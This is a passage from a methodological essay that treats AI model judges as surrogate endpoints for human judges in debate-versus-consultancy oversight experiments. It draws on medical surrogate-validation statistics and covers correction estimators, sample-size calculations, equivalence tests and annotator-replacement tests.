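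"A correlate does not a surrogate make," Fleming and DeMets wrote. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that doesn't contribute to the outcome. The disease may also harm patients in several ways, and the treatment may affect only those the surrogate measures, or only those it doesn't. But they thought the most plausible explanation for a surrogate's failure is usually that the treatment has unintended effects unrelated to the disease.

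One of their examples is a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. The treatment raised bone density in the lower spine by 35 per cent, but the treated women had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A surrogate can also miss a benefit. In children with a rare immune disorder, interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70 per cent but did not detectably improve the proposed surrogate, their cells' ability to kill bacteria.

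Fleming and DeMets also describe 16 AIDS trials that used the number of CD4 immune cells as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. The cell count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which the treatment helped patients, but also in six of the eight in which it did not. It correctly indicated whether the treatment helped in nine of the 16 trials, about the eight expected by chance. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to screen treatments in early trials and measuring the true endpoint in the definitive ones.

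Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when a trial compares blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many measures would meet the definition.

### Association within patients and between trials

Prentice's criterion is also hard to verify, because a test that finds no remaining treatment effect doesn't prove that there is none. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, replaced the yes-or-no question with two measures, estimated from several randomised trials. Their model has two stages. In the first, for patient j in trial i:

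surrogate = aᵢ + αᵢ × Z + eᵢⱼ

true endpoint = bᵢ + βᵢ × Z + uᵢⱼ

Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages without the treatment. The treatment changes the surrogate by αᵢ and the true endpoint by βᵢ. The remaining terms, e and u, describe how far each patient is from the average for that trial and treatment.

The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between e and u. It is high if patients who do better on the surrogate than others who received the same treatment in the same trial also do better on the true endpoint.

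The second stage uses each trial as one data point and asks how well α predicts β. In the simpler version of the model:

trial-level R-squared = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) × var(β)]

predicted β in a new trial = average β + [cov(α, β) / var(α)] × (new α − average α)

The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the true endpoint explained by the effects on the surrogate. It equals 1 if the effects on one endpoint are a constant multiple of the effects on the other.

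Buyse and colleagues tested time to disease progression as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer. They accepted it because the R-squared was about 0.89 within patients and 0.94 between trials or treatment centres.

In breast cancer, pathological complete response predicted individual patients' outcomes but was a poor guide to a drug's effect on those outcomes. Patients have this response if a pathologist finds no invasive tumour remaining after drug treatment given before surgery. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of later events such as relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But across trials, drugs' effects on the complete response rate explained only 3 per cent of the variation in their effects on event-free survival (trial-level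 R-squared 0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

Critics objected that 12 trials were few, that the patients had different kinds of tumour and that the treatments varied widely. Some argued that the strong association within patients was enough to make complete response a surrogate. In their 2022 paper, Buyse and colleagues reject this argument whatever the limitations of the analysis, and they give three reasons why the levels can differ:

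- A treatment can affect survival directly, for example through toxicity, without changing the surrogate.
- Patients with low-risk disease tend to do well on both measures, which creates a correlation even if the treatment's two effects are unrelated.
- Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor result on the surrogate, which can remove the difference in survival.

An association across trials can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R-squared for the time patients lived without progression was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when few further treatments were available. A more recent analysis of 22 trials found 0.46.

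### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, and yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. CAST fits this description. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out:

- Patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes.
- The treatment improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't worsen it, over its whole range.
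- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

The last condition is the hardest to check because it requires measuring true outcomes in people who have received the treatment, and the surrogate was supposed to replace that measurement.

According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), the paradox can occur even if the surrogate causes better outcomes on average, rather than just correlating with them. Suppose that raising a hormone benefits 80 per cent of patients by one unit and harms the other 20 per cent by two. Raising it in everyone would produce an average benefit of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 units. But a drug that raised it only in the 20 per cent would harm those patients while still improving the average surrogate.

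### The model judge as a surrogate

The terms carry over to oversight experiments as follows:

| Medicine | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item |
| Treatment | Protocol |
| Surrogate endpoint | Whether the model's verdict is right |
| True endpoint | Whether the human verdict is right |
| Trial | Comparison of two protocols |
| Individual-level association | Agreement on items, beyond chance |
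| Trial-level association | How well model effects predict human effects across comparisons |

The constructed example, with 90 per cent agreement and opposite rankings, is a surrogate paradox because consultancy improved the model's accuracy but lowered people's. The condition about equal surrogate values fails because people were right more often in debates than in consultancies, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was right, people were right in 71 of 72 debates and 69 of 78 consultancies. When it was wrong, they were right in 9 of 28 debates and 1 of 22 consultancies.

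However, Prentice's criterion is too strict a test for a model judge. With another model judge in the constructed example, the protocol effect was +8 points, compared with +10 for human judges. When this model judge was wrong, human judges were right in 31 per cent of debates and 21 per cent of consultancies. The protocol therefore still helped to predict the human verdict even when the model's verdict was known. This means the model judge fails the criterion, although it would have been a useful stand-in for human judges.

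The criterion also has a consequence for the size of effects. Let p be the share of human verdicts that are right when the model is right, and q the share when the model is wrong. If p and q are the same under both protocols:

H = q + (p − q) × M, and so human effect = (p − q) × model effect

Under Prentice's criterion, the human effect can't be larger than the model effect, because p − q can't be more than 1. If the model's error rates are constant, the model effect can't be larger than the human effect. In the experiments on hidden stories and COVID-19 claims, the model effect was about twice the human effect, which is incompatible with constant error rates. In the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, the effect for Claude without an injected belief was smaller than the human effect, which is incompatible with Prentice's criterion. Sampling error could account for some of these differences,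 but on the published figures neither assumption fits all three experiments.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A good medical surrogate usually lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome, as tumour shrinkage might. A model's verdict doesn't influence a person's verdict, but this doesn't rule it out as a surrogate, because a measure can predict an effect without causing it. Prentice, for example, considered using a later response as a surrogate for an earlier one that was hard to measure.

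But if neither verdict causes the other, the two judges agree only because they respond to the same things, including how hard the question is. Suppose that 60 per cent of questions are so easy that both judges are right under any protocol. On the hard ones, the judges err independently. People are right on 50 per cent of these in debate and 25 per cent in consultancy, while the model is right on 30 and 45 per cent:

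H(debate) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 80%, H(consultancy) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%

M(debate) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 72%, M(consultancy) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 78%

The model and human judges agree on 80 per cent of debates and 81 per cent of consultancies, with a kappa of about 0.5, yet their protocol effects have opposite signs. All the agreement beyond chance comes from easy questions, on which the protocol makes no difference. These questions are like low-risk patients who do well on every measure. A researcher could partly check whether easy questions are inflating agreement by calculating it separately for each group of questions of similar difficulty.

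Doctors change a patient's treatment after seeing a surrogate result, which can alter the outcome the surrogate is meant to predict. Model judges avoid this problem when the human judges never see their verdicts.

A model can judge the same question under every protocol, whereas a patient in a trial like CAST receives either the drug or the placebo, and nobody can find out what would have happened with the other. If a model and a person disagree about a transcript, the experimenter can also delete a rebuttal or a quotation and give the edited version to the model and to new human judges. This could reveal why their errors differ. Fleming and DeMets consider this kind of causal understanding necessary for a surrogate but rarely achievable in medicine.

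### Too few comparisons

The main obstacle is having too few trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten trials for estimating trial-level association. Its researchers had only two, so they grouped the hospitals by region into 28 units with a median of 170 patients. Buyse and colleagues likewise found four trials too few for the ovarian cancer analysis, so they divided the two largest by treatment centre.

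Three oversight experiments have compared debate with consultancy using both kinds of judge:

| Experiment | Model effect (points) | Human effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories (GPT-4-Turbo) | 22 | 10 |
| COVID-19 claims (Qwen2.5-7B) | 19.0 | 10.1 |
| Unfamiliar technologies (Claude Sonnet 4, no injected belief) | 2.4 | 8.9 |

The R-squared across these three pairs is 0.95, which would be excellent for a medical surrogate but is meaningless here. The human effects differ by barely one point, much less than their standard errors, so there is no real variation for the models to predict. The fitted line rises by only 0.06 human points for each model point. The three pairs also use three different model judges, so they don't validate any one judge.

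Dividing an experiment by topic, as the leukaemia researchers divided theirs by region, would give more data points but much noisier ones. Split into ten groups of claims, the COVID-19 experiment would have about 45 human sessions per protocol in each group, and each group's human effect would have a standard error of ten points. If the true effects varied between groups with a standard deviation of five points, even a model that predicted them perfectly would reach an R-squared of only about 0.2:

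5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2

A statistical model can allow for this noise, but only imprecisely. Splitting by topic also tests the model judge only on the original protocols. A new protocol is more like a drug with a new mechanism, and Buyse and colleagues warn in the 2022 paper that the old association may not hold for such a drug.

Ten separate comparisons, each with 450 human verdicts under each of two protocols, would require 9,000 verdicts. At eleven minutes each, the time a COVID-19 session took, the judging would take 1,650 hours. That is more than any of the three experiments used, but a well-funded laboratory could do it. The result would still be imprecise, because an observed correlation of 0.8 across ten comparisons has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95.

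For protocols in which the judge only reads, researchers could reuse the human judges' verdicts. They could give a new model the stored transcripts and, the same day, compare the protocol effects calculated from its verdicts with those calculated from the human verdicts. A new medical surrogate, by contrast, often needs new measurements on patients. The transcripts would eventually go out of date, as the early colorectal cancer trials did, once debaters began to argue in ways the original judges had never seen.

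## Checking a model judge's effect with a small human sample

Validating a model judge across ten pairs of protocols might take 9,000 human verdicts. A researcher who only wants to compare debate with consultancy needs far fewer, and can use them both to test the model judge's estimate of the difference and to correct it.

### How many judgments an effect needs

Suppose that people would be right in 80 per cent of all debates and 70 per cent of all consultancies. If a researcher collects n independent human judgments under each protocol, the 95 per cent interval for the human effect is the estimate plus or minus:

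1.96 × √[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / n]

With 100 judgments per protocol, the margin of error is about 12 points. If the true effect were 10 points, a study that estimated it exactly would have an interval from −2 to +22, and fewer than two in five studies of this size would find a significant difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 570 judgments per protocol, and reducing it to 3 points requires about 1,580. Collecting 570 judgments under each of two protocols would take 209 hours if each judgment took eleven minutes, as a session did in the COVID-19 experiment.

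These figures assume that every judgment comes from a different person and concerns a different question. Someone who reads arguments carefully will tend to be right repeatedly, so that person's tenth verdict adds less information than a stranger's first. If each person gives m judgments under a protocol, and the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is r, then:

equivalent independent judgments = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

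With ten judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1 between the same person's judgments, 570 judgments give only as much precision as 300 independent ones, and the interval widens from 5 points to about 7. Each further verdict from the same 57 people adds less precision, because the equivalent number of independent judgments can never exceed 57 / 0.1 = 570. Repeated measurements in general add little precision when they are highly correlated (University of Geneva statistics note, 2026). In *Power contours*, Baker, Vilidaite and Lygo (2021) plot how the numbers of people and trials jointly determine a study's chance of detecting an effect, but they recommend no single ratio of people to trials.

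The same formula applies to several judgments on one question. Khan and colleagues' 953 final verdicts covered 47 questions, about twenty verdicts per question. A twenty-first verdict on a question about one story would add little information about other stories. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, point out that researchers usually want to generalise to new materials as well as to new people, so the materials are a sample too.

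Part of the loss disappears if the same people and questions appear under both protocols. A person who is good at judging raises the mean under both, so their skill cancels in the difference. The remaining variation is in how much debate helps each person or on each question. The researcher can give each person different questions under the two protocols so that nobody remembers a question from the first.

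### Adding the average human-minus-model difference

A model can judge thousands of transcripts, which makes its condition means precise but doesn't make them match the human ones. To correct them, the researcher has people judge a random subset of the transcripts under each protocol and adds the average difference between the human and model results:

corrected accuracy = model accuracy on all transcripts + average of (human − model) on the subset

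Each verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the constructed example, where the model ranked the protocols in the opposite order to people, the average difference is +8 points in debate and −8 in consultancy. Leaving sampling error aside:

debate: 72 + 8 = 80%

consultancy: 78 − 8 = 70%

corrected effect = 80 − 70 = +10 points, instead of −6

The correction doesn't require the model to be accurate or unbiased. Averaged over random subsets, the human-minus-model difference equals the difference in all the transcripts, so the correction removes the model's bias on average. The difference in any single subset can still be off by chance.

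*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used a version of this method to combine human ratings of generated text with automatic scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and traced the version for averages to the "difference estimator" in survey sampling. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied it to experiments on people, with human subjects as the gold standard and model predictions as extra information. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives the formula for a treatment effect, which corrects each condition separately and then takes the difference, as above.

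*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* argues that the mixed-subjects design treats predictions as additional subjects, so its estimate describes a population of both people and simulations. That would be a serious fault in a study of human judges. The formula here avoids it because its expected value is the human effect alone.

### What agreement saves

The width of the corrected interval depends on how much the human-minus-model difference varies from item to item. If A is the agreement rate and the net error is the average human-minus-model difference, the variance under each protocol is:

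V = (1 − A) − (net error)²

In the constructed example, V is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936 under both protocols. If the model judges enough transcripts that chance hardly affects its averages, the interval for the effect is plus or minus 1.96 × √[(0.0936 + 0.0936) / n]. An interval of plus or minus 5 points now takes about 290 human judgments per protocol instead of 570, or 106 hours of judging instead of 209. If the model judges 5,000 transcripts per protocol, the same interval takes about 305 human judgments per protocol.

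The researcher can save a little more by giving the model's verdicts a weight, λ:

corrected accuracy = human accuracy on the subset + λ × (model accuracy on all transcripts − model accuracy on the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. The best weight is the covariance of the human and model verdicts divided by the variance of the model verdicts. In the constructed example, it is 0.66 for debates and 0.84 for consultancies. The software by van Loon and Kanopka allows a different weight in each condition. It estimates the weights on one part of the human data and applies them to the other.

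The table shows how many human judgments per protocol are needed for an interval of 5 points with three model judges from the constructed example. Throughout, people are right in 80 per cent of debates and 70 per cent of consultancies.

| Model judge | Model effect | Agreement: debate, consultancy | Judgments, weight of 1 | Judgments, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 569 | 569 |
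| Ranks the protocols in the wrong order | −6 | 90%, 90% | 288 | 246 |
| Has constant error rates | +8 | 90%, 90% | 299 | 244 |
| Errs independently of people | +10 | 68%, 58% | 1,137 | 569 |

The judge that gets the sign of the effect wrong saves as many human judgments as the judge whose effect is nearly right. The judge with exactly the right effect saves none, and giving it full weight would double the number needed. Item-level agreement is therefore valuable because it reduces the number of human judgments needed, which is not the usual reason for valuing it. Random human sampling under each protocol removes the bias.

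With a weight of 1, the model helps only if V is smaller than the variance of the human verdicts. If its errors balance out, this means it must agree with people on more than 84 per cent of debates and 79 per cent of consultancies. The plain model in the COVID-19 experiment agreed with people on 68 per cent of debates and 52 per cent of consultancies. Even with the best weight, it would have saved about 6 per cent of the human judgments in debate and almost none in consultancy, although agreement might have been higher if the model and people had judged the same transcripts.

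Chaganty and colleagues proved that, for a given correlation between automatic scores and human judgment, no unbiased method has a lower worst-case variance than theirs. Halving the human work requires a correlation of at least 0.707, even if people never disagree with one another. In their own tests, the method reduced human work by 7 to 13 per cent. For one question-answering system, an automatic score based on word overlap had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgments on individual answers, although the same score correlated well with human judgment across systems.

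Disagreement among people limits the savings too. If two people are each right in 80 per cent of debates and agree on 80 per cent of verdicts, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.375. The most a model could then save is 37.5 per cent of the human work, and it would have to predict perfectly how often people get each debate right. Models are far from perfect predictors of people. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent.

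Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias could just as well use the human data alone. At 68 per cent agreement, the researcher probably could. At 90 per cent, the correction saves about a hundred hours of judging in this example but makes the analysis more complicated.

### Testing whether two effects match

A researcher may also want to know whether the model judge could have replaced people without a correction. The human-judged subset gives a direct estimate of the error:

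error in the model effect = average (model − human) in debate − average (model − human) in consultancy

A small study can easily miss a large error, so a test for a significant error is not enough. An equivalence test requires evidence that the error is small. The researcher sets the largest tolerable error before seeing the data, then calculates a 90 per cent interval for the actual error. The two effects count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the tolerance. If the true error is as large as the tolerance, a model judge passes at most about 5 per cent of the time.

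The constructed model judge has an error of −16 points. With 100 human judgments per protocol, a typical interval for this error would run from −23 to −9, entirely outside a tolerance of 5 points. That sample is therefore usually large enough to reject a judge this bad.

Accepting a good judge takes more data. Suppose that another model also agrees with people on 90 per cent of items, but its errors balance out under each protocol, so its effect is exactly right. With 100 judgments per protocol, the interval extends about 7.4 points on each side of the estimate, so the model cannot pass a 5-point test whatever the estimate is. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 690 judgments per protocol, or about 170 if the tolerance is 10 points.

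Certifying a judge this strictly takes 690 judgments, more than the 570 needed to measure the human effect to within 5 points without any model. It therefore makes sense only for someone who plans to use the judge in many further experiments with the same protocols. For someone who needs one answer about debate and consultancy, the corrected estimate is the better choice.

The tolerance should depend on the decision that the result will inform. Suppose a developer would add a second debater only if debate raised human accuracy by at least 5 points, and expects to measure an effect of about 12 points with the model judge. An error of up to 7 points would then leave the decision unchanged. If the expected effect were 6 points, the tolerance would have to be 1 point, and checking the model judge's effect that precisely would take more human judgments than most laboratories could afford.

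A researcher can also base the tolerance on the gap in agreement between two groups of people, as in the Statistical Turing Test, a rival method that Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe in *AltRA-Test*. They prefer a one-sided test because an equivalence test would fail a model that raised agreement among the annotators. That is a good reason when the model will label items. When the model measures a protocol's effect, overestimates are harmful too, because they can lead a developer to adopt a protocol that helps people much less than it helps the model.

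### A test for replacing annotators

The alternative annotator test is the best-known formal procedure for deciding whether a model may replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set one person aside and measure how well that person's label on each item matches the labels of the others.
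2. Measure how well the model's label matches the same others, and record whether the model or the person did at least as well.
3. Test whether the model's advantage over that person is significant, after an allowance for the model's lower cost (0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts).
4. Repeat this for every person, correct for multiple tests, and approve the model if it beats at least half of them.

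Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. Results also differed within a single task. On a dataset of skin-lesion images, the models passed the test for colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test is well suited to deciding whether a model can replace annotators, but a model can pass it and still get the protocol effect wrong. Suppose three people each agree and disagree with the model in the same pattern as the people in the constructed example, and are otherwise independent of one another. They would agree with one another on about 86 per cent of debates and 82 per cent of consultancies, while the model would agree with each of them on 90 per cent of both. With 100 items per protocol and the allowance for crowd workers, the model would typically pass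 the test easily under each protocol, because it matches a typical person better than another person does. It would still reverse the effect, because its few errors lean in opposite directions under the two protocols.

AltRA-Test removes the original test's requirement that the same people label every item. That requirement is awkward in oversight experiments because each person can judge only a few long transcripts. Omar and colleagues draw several human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and test whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. AltRA-Test still measures agreement on items, so a researcher choosing between protocols would also need a test of effects.

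### Choosing what people judge

The researcher should sample human judgments separately under every protocol. In the constructed example, the human-minus-model difference is +8 in debates and −8 in the other protocol, so a correction based on the pooled data would be zero and leave the effect at −6. Sampling only debates would not solve this either. Applying the +8 correction to both protocols would also leave the effect at −6, while applying it only to debates would give 80 − 78 = +2.

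Arawjo gives an example of a similar mistake. Six model judges generally agree with human raters in the pooled data, but the judges' averaged scores show a spurious difference between two groups.

Within each protocol, the sample has to be random, because the model's errors on a chosen subset, such as transcripts on which its confidence is low, may differ from its errors elsewhere. Researchers who want more human verdicts on those transcripts can sample them more heavily if they record each transcript's chance of selection and weight its verdict by the inverse of that chance. A transcript with three times the usual chance then counts a third as much.

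When the judge only reads, people and the model should read the same transcripts, which raises agreement and saves human work. When the judge asks questions, the researcher can instead pair human and model judges by question and let each hold its own session. The correction remains valid as long as the model's sessions on the sampled questions run the same way as its other sessions, but lower agreement will reduce the savings.

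The number of human judgments can differ between protocols. If the model agrees with people on 96 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, with balanced errors, equal sampling would take about 370 judgments under each protocol, or 740 in total, for an interval of plus or minus 5 points. Human-minus-model differences vary more in consultancy, so about 200 debates and 445 consultancies, or 645 judgments in total, would give the same precision.

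When a researcher compares several protocols, those with similar results need the most human judgments to tell apart. Suppose there are six protocols and the model judge behaves as in the constructed example. With 100 human judgments per protocol, the interval for a difference between two protocols is about 8.5 points either way, which is narrow enough to drop the clearly worse ones. Narrowing it to 3 points takes about 800 judgments per protocol, or 4,800 for all six. Screening all six with 100 judgments each and then collecting 800 new ones for each of the best two takes only 2,200. The final comparison should use only the new judgments, because a protocol that reached the last two partly by luck will look better in the screening data than it is.

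A pilot study can help divide the budget between people and models. In a simulated example, van Loon and Kanopka assume that a human response costs $5 and a model prediction costs one cent. With $5,000, the best design uses 970 people and adds predictions for 7,500 further cases. Its variance is a little over half that of a study with 1,000 people and no predictions. The simulation was designed to make the predictions fairly accurate, so a real pilot may show that the study needs more people or that the model isn't worth including.

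### Comparing people with people

A second human panel shows how much two effects can differ when both come from people. Studies of digital twins made a similar comparison for single answers, measuring a twin's accuracy against how well people reproduced their own answers. An oversight experiment can do this for effects by recruiting two panels in the same way and calculating the effect of debate separately for each.

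Chance will account for a good deal of the gap between the panels. If each panel gives 100 judgments per protocol on separate transcripts, the effects they measure can easily differ by up to 17 points, even when the panels come from the same population. If both panels read the same transcripts and agree as often as the three people above, that figure falls to 11 points. A small second panel could therefore make a poor model judge look acceptable. The researcher should compare intervals for the true differences rather than the two observed gaps.

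A third panel from a different source would instead measure how much the effect varies between groups of people. In the COVID-19 experiment, the effects for mainstream and skeptical judges were about 10 points apart, although that could be chance. If such a gap were real, a model judge whose effect was 5 points from the two groups' average would be no further from it than either group.

Such variation is one reason to doubt that human judges are a gold standard. Researchers also select the human judges in oversight experiments. Khan and colleagues, for example, kept 21 of their 30. Hullman and colleagues write that few studies comparing models with people account for noise and bias in the human results. If human judgments are unreliable, why should a researcher correct a more consistent model to match them?

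Whether human mistakes are a problem depends on what the experiment measures. An annotation project often uses human labels as the standard because nobody knows the right answer, so human mistakes make that standard less accurate. An oversight experiment already has an answer key and measures how often people reach the right answer under each protocol, so their mistakes are part of the result.

Verdicts from careless participants don't show what someone judging carefully would conclude. If 15 per cent of the verdicts are random clicks under both protocols, a true effect of 10 points will be measured as 8.5, and the estimate of an accurate model judge will look too high. Researchers can exclude such verdicts with attention checks or minimum reading times, but should set the exclusion rules before looking at the results.

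If the human judges were trained and screened, the corrected effect is an estimate for people who would pass the same training and screening. It may be wrong for crowd workers. A developer who will hire doctors to oversee medical answers should therefore recruit doctors for the human sample.
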